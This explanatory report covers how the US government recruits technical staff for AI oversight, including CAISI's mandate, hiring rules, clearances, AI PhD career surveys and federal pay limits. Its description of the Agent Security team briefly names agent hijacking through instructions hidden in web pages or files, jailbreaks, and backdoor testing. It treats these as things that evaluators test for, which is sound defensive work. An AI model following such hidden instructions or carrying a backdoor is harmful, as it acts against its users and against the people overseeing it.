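# Recruiting technical experts into government AI oversight: pay, career preferences and security clearances

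## Why does AI oversight need technical staff, and how does a government hire them?

AI oversight bodies are government bodies that test AI models, set standards for them or enforce rules on the companies that develop them. People who can build or test an advanced model are scarce, and many work for the companies that make the models. Oversight bodies therefore recruit from the same small pool as the firms they examine, but must follow public-service rules on pay, citizenship, background checks and financial interests that mostly do not bind those firms.

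The main American example is a small Commerce Department unit that has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). The change also shifted the centre's mandate towards national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that costed the centre's work in 2026. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order kept the existing legal definition, so the new term means the same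 technology. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and documents from before that autumn use the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which is to test and advise. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), and helps industry write voluntary standards. It cannot compel a company to do anything. Lutnick told an audience in May 2025 that "we’re not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

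Companies take part through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, asks developers of the most capable models to give the government access to a new system for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies receive it. That review is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NIST as an agency to consult in it. A regulator with enforcement powers would need at least the same testing skills, because it would have to defend its findings if a company disputed them.

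### What the technical staff do

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, including Frontier Assessment, Cyber and Chem/Bio. Frontier Assessment measures the general capabilities of American and foreign models and works with companies on tests before release. Cyber tests whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and automate the steps of an attack. Chem/Bio tests models, including those that predict or design biological molecules, and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

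Agent Security deals with AI agents, systems that act on a computer by themselves. Its staff test these systems by attacking them, which is known as red-teaming. They look for agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do things it would normally refuse. Applied Systems studies models in ordinary use, for instance by measuring how much faster people work with one. Partnerships manages the agreements with companies and drafts guidelines. One current draft, NIST's SP 2400-801, covers how to measure the "uplift" a model gives its users and is open for public comment until February 2027.

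An evaluation before release runs roughly as follows. The company gives the centre access to the model. The staff choose or write the tasks, then connect the model to a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and try again after a failure. They try several scaffolds, because a model that fails with one may succeed with another. They run the tasks, often many times, and then read what the model did, because the score alone doesn't show how it succeeded or why it failed. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

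Some of this work is research, because nobody yet knows how to do it well. IFP includes tests for backdoors and for resistance to attack in this group, and thinks a centre could add many more people there before returns diminished. Frontier Assessment's search for ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks also seems to be research, as does Applied Systems' work on whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Other work needs good engineers to build software that can run a large set of tests on each new model, reliably and at short notice. IFP expects a set of tests, once built, to last for years before it needs a major update, so a centre can hire engineers early and later move them from building tests to running them. Cyber and Chem/Bio also need security specialists, biologists and chemists, who know which steps of a real attack are hard.

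In practice, the work of researchers and engineers overlaps. When NIST advertised a post in Frontier Assessment, the job combined developing new methods and running machine-learning experiments with work on evaluation software and infrastructure. At the lower of the post's two levels, applicants could qualify with experience in either AI research or building software. For that post and one in Agent Security, applicants could qualify only through experience, not with a degree alone. Doctoral research can provide that experience, but the number of AI PhDs in government is only a rough guide to whether an oversight body has the staff it needs.

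An agency without technical staff can still read a company's safety report, but it will struggle to tell a reassuring result from a weak test. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed nine out of ten hacking tasks. The model may lack the skill, or the developer may have used a poor scaffold or allowed one attempt where a real attacker would make fifty. Someone who has run such tests knows to ask about this and can recognize a plausible answer. The companies also hold most of the facts. IFP points out that competition keeps much knowledge about the newest models secret, and that what becomes public circulates more among experts than among officials. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

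A government could instead buy expertise from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have the staff and secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. IFP likewise thinks that people outside government can do much of the research on backdoors. Both proposals would reduce the number of experts an agency has to employ, but it would still need some. Under the Federation's plan, federal agencies keep the final decision, and their officials must be able to understand an assessment before they can overrule it.

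Skilled staff do not guarantee access. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The government needs officials who are able to ask those questions.

### From advertisement to first day

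None of CAISSI's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, but earlier advertisements show how applications work. An engineer at an AI company who wanted to join the Agent Security team, for example, would have to be a US citizen. She would apply through USAJOBS, the government's job site, with a résumé of no more than two pages, since reviewers ignore anything after the second. NIST would also invite her to answer four essay questions, which nobody scores, and ask her to certify that she wrote the answers without a consultant or a language model. Because the government classes the job as information technology, she would have to show four general competencies, including customer service, as well as her AI experience.

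An applicant's experience determines her pay grade. Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades, GS-1 to GS-15, with ten steps in each. Employees in expensive areas receive a supplement, and the law caps total salary, at about $195,000 in 2025. NIST has its own pay system, which merges the grades into broader bands and ties rises to performance, but it still uses GS grades to assess applicants' experience. For the lower of the two bands it advertised, applicants need a year of specialised work at the level of GS-12 or above, and for the higher band, a year at GS-14 or above.

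How NIST may choose a candidate depends on the legal category of the job. Most permanent civilian posts belong to the competitive service, where an agency normally advertises the job, scores and ranks the applicants, gives preference to military veterans and hires from the top of the list. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the ranking when candidates are scarce. NIST used it for this job, citing a severe shortage. Its personnel office checks each application against the minimum requirements and passes everyone who meets them to the hiring official, without scoring them or giving veterans preference.

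The excepted service covers jobs filled outside the standard competitive procedure. One category, Schedule A, is for posts where the usual examination would be impractical. Agencies have more freedom in how they fill excepted-service jobs, and sometimes in what they pay. IFP names the excepted service, together with NIST's special grades for senior scientists, as a way to pay research leaders more than GS-15 allows.

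If the official picks her, she receives a conditional offer. She then takes a drug test and fills in a questionnaire about her past. Investigators compare her answers with records and, for more sensitive posts, interview people who know her. The agency uses this background investigation to decide whether she is suitable for federal employment. Most government jobs require one, even if they don't involve secrets.

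A security clearance is a separate, formal decision that a person may see classified information. She cannot apply for one herself. The agency must request it, and only for a job that needs it. CAISSI's mandate refers to unclassified evaluations, but the centre also works with the intelligence agencies, so some posts are more likely to need a clearance than others. If the full investigation would take too long, the government can grant an interim clearance, which gives temporary access after an initial review.

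Ethics rules apply to every post. Within 30 days of starting, and every year after, a new hire files a confidential financial report, Form OGE-450, which an ethics official checks against her duties for conflicts. Federal criminal law forbids employees to take part in official matters that affect their own financial interests. If she holds shares in a company whose models she would test, she may have to sell them or stay away from that work. At a centre that tests only a handful of companies' models, staying away could rule out much of the job. Because the form is filed after she starts, a careful candidate finds out what she would have to do before resigning from her old post.

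Even then, NIST may require her to serve a trial year. Her employment ends after that year unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her advances the public interest. Her appointment also has a limited term, which NIST can extend up to four years without a new competition.

### How AI companies pay

Unlike government jobs, jobs at AI companies usually pay a combination of salary, yearly bonus and equity, meaning shares in the company or options to buy them at a fixed price. Equity is often the largest part for senior technical staff. The company promises it at the start, but it "vests", meaning the employee earns it gradually, commonly over four years with nothing in the first twelve months. An employee who leaves normally loses any equity that has not vested.

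Suppose the company promised her 4,800 shares when each was worth $50, a grant of $240,000. A quarter of the shares vest after one year, and 100 more vest every month after that. After eighteen months she owns 1,800 shares and is still waiting for 3,000. If the price has risen to $200, the unvested shares are worth $600,000, two and a half times the original value of the whole grant. Many employers also make a fresh grant every year or so, each with its own four-year schedule, so someone who has stayed for years still has unvested shares to lose by leaving.

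Shares and options can gain or lose value. An option is worthless if the shares trade below the price at which its holder may buy them. Staff of an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

Comparisons between public and private pay depend heavily on how they treat bonuses and equity. One can compare a government salary with the company's salary alone, with salary, bonus and the shares that vest in a typical year, or with what a particular person would forfeit by resigning on a particular day. For the same engineer, the highest of these figures may be several times the lowest, and a federal agency has no equity to offer in return.

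### What may keep people away

Pay is the most obvious reason a technical expert might turn down a government job, but there are others. She may doubt that she would keep learning and advancing in government, or fear that industry would value her less when she returned. She may also doubt that she could choose her research problems, publish her results and get enough computing power. Eligibility rules on citizenship, clearances and financial interests can exclude her even if she wants the job. A long wait between application and first day gives other employers time to make her an offer.

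Political risk is the chance that a technical expert's job will change because the government's priorities do. CAISI is exposed to this risk because Congress has not established it by statute, as the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, notes in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The administration can therefore rename or redirect the centre at will. In October 2026 it was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

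Most research on these barriers concerns AI specialists or government technologists in general, and little of it is specifically about the staff of oversight bodies. The barriers also overlap, which makes it hard to measure each one separately. For example, an engineer who expects their shares to keep rising would see an ethics rule that forces them to sell as a pay cut too.

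## How many AI PhDs enter government, and what do they say they want from a job?

About 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took a job in government in 2024, the latest year with figures, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics. Another 63% went to industry and 32% to universities. The remaining 4% or so were self-employed, unemployed or in work that fitted none of these groups. The report's text gives 65% for industry because that figure covers only graduates who entered one of the three sectors.

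The figures come from the Taulbee Survey, a yearly questionnaire in which North American departments that award PhDs in computing report where their new PhDs went. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) sorts the jobs by specialty. In the academic year 2023–24, 463 new PhDs in AI or machine learning stayed in the United States or Canada, and their departments knew what 459 of them were doing. Nine of those 459, or 2%, had gone into government. Another 288 had gone into industry, most of them to research jobs, and 145 had gone to universities. New PhDs in security, whom oversight bodies also need, went into government a little more often (four of 85).

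So few AI PhDs enter government that the percentage for a single year means little. In 2021 the government share was 0.7%, which was two people. Stanford HAI describes a gradual rise since then, but the 2024 share would have stayed below 1% if five of that year's nine government entrants had chosen differently. The number entering government each year since 2010, calculated by subtracting industry and academia from the totals in Stanford's chart, has stayed between two and nine. In 2014 it was eight of the 136 graduates who entered the three main sectors, or about 6%, and in 2024 it was nine of 442. Different departments respond each year, so the comparison is rough, but government seems to have kept taking about the same small number of AI PhDs while the number graduating has roughly tripled.

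The true number is higher than nine, since only 157 of 314 departments answered in 2024, and they named no specialty for 545 of their 2,352 graduates. But it is probably not much higher. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency, runs a census of new doctoral graduates, and more than 90% of them answer, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients* shows that 2.4% of the 2024 graduates with a definite job were going into government, and 1.8% of those in computer science proper. That is about 31 people in the whole of computing, only some of whom would be AI specialists. The count leaves out graduates starting postdocs (temporary research posts) and the 22% still looking for work or further study. Even so, probably no more than a few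 dozen AI PhDs a year go straight from American universities into government.

There are no later figures for AI PhDs yet. The doctoral chapter of the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* gives jobs only for computing PhDs as a whole. US departments knew what 1,515 of their 2024–25 graduates were doing. Of those, 44 (2.9%) were in government, 61.7% were in industry and 32.2% were in academia. The departments did not know what another 578 were doing. The number of departments that responded to the survey fell from 157 to 141. The response rate rose from 50% to 62% only because the association invited 226 departments instead of 314.

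The newer survey also casts some doubt on the return of AI PhDs to universities that Stanford HAI emphasises. Between 2022 and 2024, the yearly number entering the three main sectors grew by 80, and academia accounted for 66 of that increase. Among computing PhDs in general, the shift may already be over. In the 63 departments that had answered the Computing Research Association's survey every year since 2020, academia's share rose to 40.1% in 2024 and fell to 33.1% in 2025, while government's share stayed small.

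All these sources count only first jobs, so they miss people who join an oversight body later, such as after five years at an AI company or after a postdoc. Of the 145 AI PhDs who entered academia in 2024, 62 took postdocs and will choose an employer again within a few years. Other people do government work while employed by contractors. Remco Zwetsloot, then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, told Federal News Network that federal contractors were big employers of people with AI skills. The counts also don't show why only nine AI PhDs entered government. Few may want a government job, or government may offer them few jobs.

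### What AI PhDs look for in a job

Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed people who had written an AI-related dissertation at one of 20 top-ranked American universities, mostly between 2014 and 2018, for *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020). They identified nearly 3,500 such people and found email addresses for 2,325. Of these, 254 completed the questionnaire between November 2019 and January 2020, a response rate of 11%. Among the respondents, 58% were US citizens and 83% worked in the United States.

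Respondents rated how important each of a list of factors was in making a job attractive. Between 64% and 70% called each of the top four extremely important: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, the ability to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half said the same of location, salary and the chance to have a positive social impact. Family considerations and access to computing power and data ranked lower. A majority rated each factor at least somewhat important, so respondents said they cared about pay, but less than about the top four factors.

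Economists distinguish between stated preferences (what people say they would choose) and revealed preferences (what they actually choose). People describing an ideal job don't have to give up one feature for another, and they may rank the features differently when they do. Aiken and colleagues partly allowed for this by also asking respondents to pick up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose where to work after the PhD. As with the ideal job, half or more named each of the four leading factors. But 63% also named location, which had seemed secondary in the ideal job, and social impact was less prominent than before.

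People may rationalize past decisions, so their accounts are not quite revealed preferences. Even so, both changes are bad for government recruiters. An agency with offices in only one or two cities will lose candidates over location, however good the work is. Social impact, the main thing respondents found attractive about government, counted for less in their real decisions.

### How they see government

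Respondents were much less open to working in government than for the employers that usually hire them. In the survey, 75% said they were at least somewhat likely to consider a job in academia, 68% at a large company, 44% at a small company, 34% at a non-profit organisation and 31% in government.

To learn why, Aiken and colleagues asked each respondent to rate a typical job in two sectors, from extremely unattractive to extremely attractive. They assigned the sectors at random so that people would not simply rate their own. In all, 101 respondents rated a government job. The table shows their ratings alongside the importance of each factor.

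| Factor | Share calling it extremely important | Typical government job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunities for growth | 64–70% | Least attractive of the five sectors |
| Colleagues and professional culture | 64–70% | Least attractive of the five sectors |
| Ability to pursue research interests | 64–70% | Least attractive of the five sectors |
| Interesting technical challenges | 64–70% | Less attractive than academia or companies |
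| Salary and benefits | About half | Unattractive, but better than non-profits |
| Positive social impact | About half | Somewhat attractive |
| Computing power and data | Fewer | Behind academia and large companies, ahead of small companies and non-profits |

Government came last on three of the four factors that respondents cared about most. They also considered its pay poor, but they found academic pay unattractive too and still preferred academia to every other sector. Low pay therefore cannot be the whole reason for government's unpopularity in this group. Universities compensate for lower salaries mainly with freedom and good colleagues, and respondents did not expect to find either in government.

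These ratings mostly reflect government's reputation among outsiders, since about 92% of respondents worked in academia or the private sector. Zwetsloot told Federal News Network that the low opinion of colleagues in government was wrong in many places, and suggested that agencies send their own data scientists to recruiting events to show it. He may be right, but a bad reputation puts off applicants even if it is unfair. With 101 raters, small differences between sectors could be due to chance. The low marks for growth, colleagues and research freedom are consistent enough with one another that chance is unlikely to explain all three.

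Most respondents had career plans before anyone from government could have reached them. When they began the PhD, 80% were interested in an academic career in the United States and 60% in the American private sector (they could name up to three paths), while far fewer mentioned government. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a companion report on the same 254 people, shows that 93% had planned an American career, nearly always in academia, the private sector or both. By the time of the survey, they were most likely to consider a job in the sector where they already worked. Students who don't have government in mind at the start may therefore be harder to recruit later, unless something disrupts their plans.

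### Citizens and non-citizens

US citizens were more open to working in government than the other respondents. Catherine Aiken, the survey's lead author, told Federal News Network that about 37% of citizens would consider a government job. The figure for the whole sample was 31%, so it must have been roughly 23% among the 108 non-citizens. The difference is statistically significant, and it is good news for federal agencies, since many of their jobs are open only to citizens. It may also reflect those rules, because non-citizens who know they can't apply have little reason to say they would consider a government job.

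The two groups also gave different reasons for choosing their first job after the PhD. Among citizens, 42% counted social impact as one of their main considerations, 43% closeness to family and friends, and 41% salary and benefits. Among non-citizens working in the United States, 61% named salary, 44% immigration concerns and only 12% family and friends. The salary gap may partly reflect circumstances, since Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between citizens and non-citizens in how important salary was in making a future job attractive.

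An agency that can hire only citizens is thus recruiting from the group that mentions money less and usefulness more. Four in ten of the citizens still listed salary among their top considerations, though their answers reflect the job market of the 2010s.

### How much weight the survey can bear

If the sample of 254 were random, the share of AI PhDs who would consider government would probably lie between 25% and 37%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 0.057, or about 6 percentage points, when *p* = 0.31 and *n* = 254. Government's 31% and the non-profits' 34% are therefore too close to rank, but large companies' 68% is higher by far more than chance would explain. The 37% figure for citizens has a wider margin, about 8 points, because the sample included only 146 of them.

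The more serious risk, which the formula does not cover, is that the 11% who answered differ from the 89% who did not. People who will spend 18 minutes on a questionnaire from a Washington policy institute may be more interested in public service than their classmates. The 31% is about 79 people. If nobody who ignored the email would consider a government job, the true share would be about 3% of those contacted. There is no particular reason to believe this extreme case, but the survey cannot rule out a share between 3% and 31%. Aiken and colleagues checked that their respondents resembled the full list in where they took their first degree, where they worked and when they finished their PhDs, but those checks cannot detect a difference in interest in public service.

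The survey overrepresented academics, who made up 54% of respondents but only 34% of recent AI PhDs in earlier CSET research that traced careers through CVs. The private sector employed 38% of respondents, compared with 60% of the PhDs in the earlier research. Academics are easier to contact because they list their email addresses on university websites, and they may also be more willing to help with a survey.

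This imbalance probably has little effect on the 31% figure. Correcting it would move about a fifth of the sample from academia to industry, so even a 10-point gap between academics and company staff in openness to government would change the figure by only about 2 points. The ranking of job factors is more likely to be skewed, because many of the academics had presumably already turned down a company salary in favour of research freedom. A sample with too many academics is likely to overstate how much AI PhDs as a whole value that freedom and understate how much they value pay.

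The 31% who would consider government may be sincere even though only 2% go there, because respondents could choose several sectors but a person takes only one main job. Most respondents were open to more than one sector, since the five percentages add up to 252. If AI PhDs had picked at random among the sectors they would consider, about an eighth might have gone into government. The rest of the shortfall could come from a preference for other employers or from a lack of vacancies. Student surveys have shown the same kind of gap. In one reported in Nextgov's *STEM students ponder public service* (2014), a quarter of students ranked government among their three favourite industries, but only 2% planned to join the federal workforce.

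Zwetsloot told Federal News Network that the 31% was probably "plenty" to fill many of the government's needs for PhDs, and that many agencies did not yet know whether they needed a PhD at all. He has a point on numbers alone. If 31% of the roughly 3,500 people on the original list would consider government, that is over 1,000 people from about five years of graduates at 20 universities, and an AI testing centre needs a small fraction of that. But it needs people with particular skills, at a particular time, who will take the job once they have seen the offer. Asking people whether they would consider a sector doesn't show how many meet those conditions.

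### Few recruiters call

Only 19% of respondents had ever been in contact with a recruiter or anyone else about a government job, while most had heard from companies and universities. Even if everyone in that 19% belonged to the 31% who would consider government, another 12% of all respondents were open to it but had never been in contact with anyone about it. That is at least a third of those interested.

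Aiken and colleagues say it is unclear whether more recruiting would make more AI PhDs consider government. They recognise that government might attract more of them by asking, but also that recruiters may avoid people who are unlikely to say yes, in which case the low contact rate results from low interest. They add that agencies may also have fewer posts to fill.

Other surveys link familiarity with public-sector work to interest in it, but don't show which comes first. MissionSquare Research Institute, which studies the public-sector workforce, found that computer science students were among the least likely to know that public employers had jobs in their field. In the same survey, students who had done internships or been to career fairs tended to be more interested in public-sector work, but they may have done these things because they were already interested. An agency could test whether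 outreach increases interest by contacting a random half of a list of new AI PhDs and comparing how many from each half later apply. This would cost little more than ordinary recruiting.

The survey's wording also limits it, because it asked about "government", which covers weapons laboratories and statistics offices as well as bodies that test AI models. Researchers who want to study dangerous capabilities might find a testing centre far more interesting than a typical agency, while others might see compliance work as the end of their research careers. The published results include no factors related to security clearances, financial disclosure or the length of the hiring process, so the survey cannot show how many people these put off.

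### Researchers beyond American universities

For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed a more international and more select group at almost the same time. They wrote to 3,030 researchers, most of whom had papers recently accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed the survey. The respondents lived in 27 countries, with 209 in the United States and 54 in Britain.

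When asked about moving to another country, 91% of respondents counted professional opportunities and environment as important, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, and 60% personal relations in the country. Fewer mentioned the ease of immigrating or the incentives the country offered (47%), or immigration difficulties where they lived (24%).

This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI researchers put their work first, because the survey didn't list pay as a separate option. Respondents could choose any number of six factors, and someone who cared mainly about salary would probably have chosen professional opportunities. The 66% figure for political climate may matter more to a government. The question was about choosing a country, not an employer, but a public agency is more exposed to politics than a company or university.

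In the same survey, 58% of researchers living outside the United States saw a better than one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The figure for Britain was 35%. A government that limits its technical jobs to citizens excludes most of these researchers, even after they move to the country.

### Attitudes to military work

Objections to government work, and above all to military work, are one explanation for AI researchers' low interest in government, but surveys suggest that outright refusal is less common than the best-known protest implied. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in summer 2018 against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Defense Department. The signatories were a vocal minority of a very large company.

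In 2019 CSET asked AI professionals at American companies how they felt about working on projects for the Defense Department. About 38% were positive, 40% were neutral and just under a quarter were negative, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. The same review compares these answers with a 2021 RAND Corporation survey of software engineers, in which most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI. In both surveys, the answers depended heavily on what the technology would do. In an experiment within the CSET survey, respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones. In the RAND survey, 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised.

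Only 1.4% of the people CSET contacted answered its survey (164 people), and only 1.1% answered RAND's (1,178 people). People with strong feelings for or against the military had more reason than others to reply. RAND also asked whether people were comfortable with the work, which is a weaker test than whether they would be willing to do it. Neither survey asked about leaving a company to join the government.

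The reasons people gave for refusing are useful to an oversight body. In the CSET survey, 59% said that causing harm was the most convincing reason not to take on defence work. The next most common concern was a lack of control over matters such as publication, money and the project's aims. Concern about harm should be weaker for work that prevents it. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* partly supports this, since around 40% of respondents said that stronger commitments to safety and privacy, or a defensive purpose, would make them more willing. A testing centre that looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models could describe its work in those terms, although nobody in either survey was asked about such a centre. If officials decide what the centre's researchers may publish, the concern about control applies to it as much as to the military.

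Trust is another difficulty. Only a minority of the AI professionals in that survey trusted the US government or military to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents trusted their own employers and universities more. People who knew the Defense Department better were more positive about its projects. About half of the respondents had worked for a company with defence contracts. That experience may have reassured them, or people with objections may have avoided such companies.

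### Have their preferences changed?

No later survey appears to have put CSET's questions about government to a new group of AI PhDs, though newer surveys cover parts of the subject. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examines the job searches of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, 65% of whom had applied to at least one large technology company. Its questions covered pay, location, ethics and professional development, among other things, but not government jobs. Semafor, a news outlet, and G42, an AI company, surveyed 750 AI professionals in the United States and concluded that they valued cutting-edge projects and the freedom to experiment above pay. This agrees with CSET's ranking and adds responses from the technology workforce, which was underrepresented in CSET's survey. However, G42 has an interest in the subject, and the report advises employers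 on how to hire.

Career intentions can change much faster than surveys are repeated. *Before the Exodus* recorded the plans of 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government made major changes to science funding in early 2025. Compared with how they recalled feeling six months earlier, the share who said they were likely to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points, to barely half, and the share likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 points. These were not AI researchers, who have more employers to choose from. But if six months of policy changes can shift intentions this much in one field, answers about government from 2019 are a poor guide to what AI PhDs think of it in 2026.

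Pay has also changed since the CSET respondents ranked salary low in 2019. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes offers to new graduates that AI companies had not yet begun to make at that time. Those companies were competing with hedge funds, which could already pay a researcher fresh from a PhD $1 million or more. People who rank salary below research freedom have in mind the differences in pay that they know. Someone who would give up $50,000 a year for a better research environment may not give up $500,000, even though her preferences are the same. The 2019 ranking therefore cannot show how today's graduates would weigh a government offer against one from industry.

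## How large is the pay gap?

In February 2026 CAISI offered engineers and scientists on its Agent Security team $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of a software engineer in the AI industry at more than $500,000. The gap between these figures is at least $300,000 a year, but the industry figure probably includes shares as well as salary. A new graduate would give up much less by working in government, and a leading researcher could give up far more.

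### What the government can pay

Federal law caps General Schedule salaries at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for cabinet secretaries, agency heads and other senior appointees. This cap sets the upper end of CAISI's range. Level IV pays $197,200, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), and NIST's advertised salaries stop at the same amount. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists the same range for a CAISI post. Two months earlier, NIST (2025) had advertised a CAISI research post at $120,579 to $195,200, about 1% less at each end.

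The pay ceiling reduces the differences between salaries near the top of the scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers employees around Dallas, shows grade 15 pay rising by about $5,360 a step until it reaches the ceiling. Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200, although step 10 would otherwise pay about $209,000. Employees in San Francisco, where CAISSI has an office, reach the ceiling sooner because their local supplement is larger.

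CAISI's range also combines two pay bands, and the lower band covers most of it. Outside CAISI, NIST's *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst (Information Technology Laboratory)* (2026) offered $121,785 to $187,093 for the lower band. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist, Division Chief Research Services Office Job in Boulder, CO* (2026) offered $164,956 to $197,200 for the higher band. If the same limits apply at CAISI, the top of the higher band pays only about $10,000 more than the top of the lower band.

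The higher band requires much more, however. When NIST sought a scientist to evaluate biological AI models, it wanted candidates at that level to have shown exceptional research leadership, such as through many highly cited papers or a widely used benchmark or model. Companies compete hardest for people with records like that.

An agency can exceed the ceiling in a few cases. An OPM notice in the Federal Register allows salaries of up to $228,000 for certain senior-level and scientific posts. According to the America First Policy Institute, an agency can also give an employee a yearly award of up to $10,000 ($25,000 with OPM approval) and a bonus of up to 25% of salary (50% with OPM approval).

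For most employees, salary, awards and bonuses together also can't exceed the rate for level I of the Executive Schedule, now $253,100 a year. An engineer on $197,200 could therefore receive at most $55,900 extra in a year, even if OPM approved a 50% bonus. The limit is $292,300 for senior staff whose agency has a certified performance appraisal system. OPM can also approve "critical position pay", which the America First Policy Institute suggests using to take some AI jobs above the normal maximum. The Defense Department can separately hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" and pay them outside the usual range. An agency has to decide to use these powers and find the money in its budget, so applicants can't count on them.

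Federal salaries may not rise in 2027. In August 2026 the White House planned to freeze civilian pay, with exceptions for law enforcement, according to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026). Three months later, dozens of unions were still asking Congress to override the plan and raise pay by at least 3.8%, as Federal News Network's *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump’s federal pay freeze* (2026) reports.

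### Federal and private pay in general

Two official estimates compare federal pay with pay elsewhere, but neither separates out AI specialists. One is from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, and the other is from the Federal Salary Council, which advises on General Schedule pay. According to Government Executive (2024), conservatives favour CBO's estimate, while Democrats and federal unions usually cite the Council's. The union IFPTE, for example, used the Council's estimate in a letter to Congress after the White House announced the 2027 freeze.

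The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) uses a household survey to compare federal workers with similar private-sector workers at large firms, adjusting for education, occupation, experience, location and several personal characteristics. Wages include bonuses. Benefits, such as health insurance, pensions and paid leave, are valued at their cost to the employer. The table shows how far federal pay was above or below private pay.

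| Highest qualification | Wages | Benefits | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school diploma or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | −29% | +1% | −22% |

Federal workers with a doctorate or professional degree earned $62.30 an hour on average, while their private-sector counterparts earned $87.40. The difference is about $52,000 over a working year of 2,080 hours. Better benefits make up for lower wages among federal workers with a bachelor's degree, but not among those with doctorates, because employers in both sectors spend about the same on benefits for workers at that level.

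Federal workers with doctorates fall furthest behind their private-sector counterparts, mainly because federal salaries rise less with qualifications and performance. In CBO's comparison, people with a doctorate or professional degree earn on average 73% more than those with a bachelor's in the private sector, but only 37% more in the federal government. Much of the gap is among the best-paid. The top tenth of highly educated private workers earn far more than the top tenth of similar federal workers, which raises the private average. CBO thinks federal wages may vary less because pay is capped and managers have difficulty rewarding their best staff.

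Across all levels of education, federal wages went from 3% above private wages in 2011–2015 to 10% below them in 2022. CBO attributes about 11 percentage points of that 13-point drop to general federal pay rises that were smaller than private wage growth.

However, the 29% figure is a poor guide to the pay gap in AI. It combines PhDs with doctors and lawyers, and CBO's sample of 1,155 federal workers included only about 115 people at that level of education. The comparison also leaves out stock options, a large part of pay at AI companies. The private wage of $87.40 an hour comes to about $182,000 a year, which is within CAISI's advertised range. CBO's estimate therefore describes what a highly educated professional in an ordinary field gives up by working for the government. It may also overstate the value of government benefits to someone who stays only briefly, because the most valuable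 benefit is a pension that requires enough years of service.

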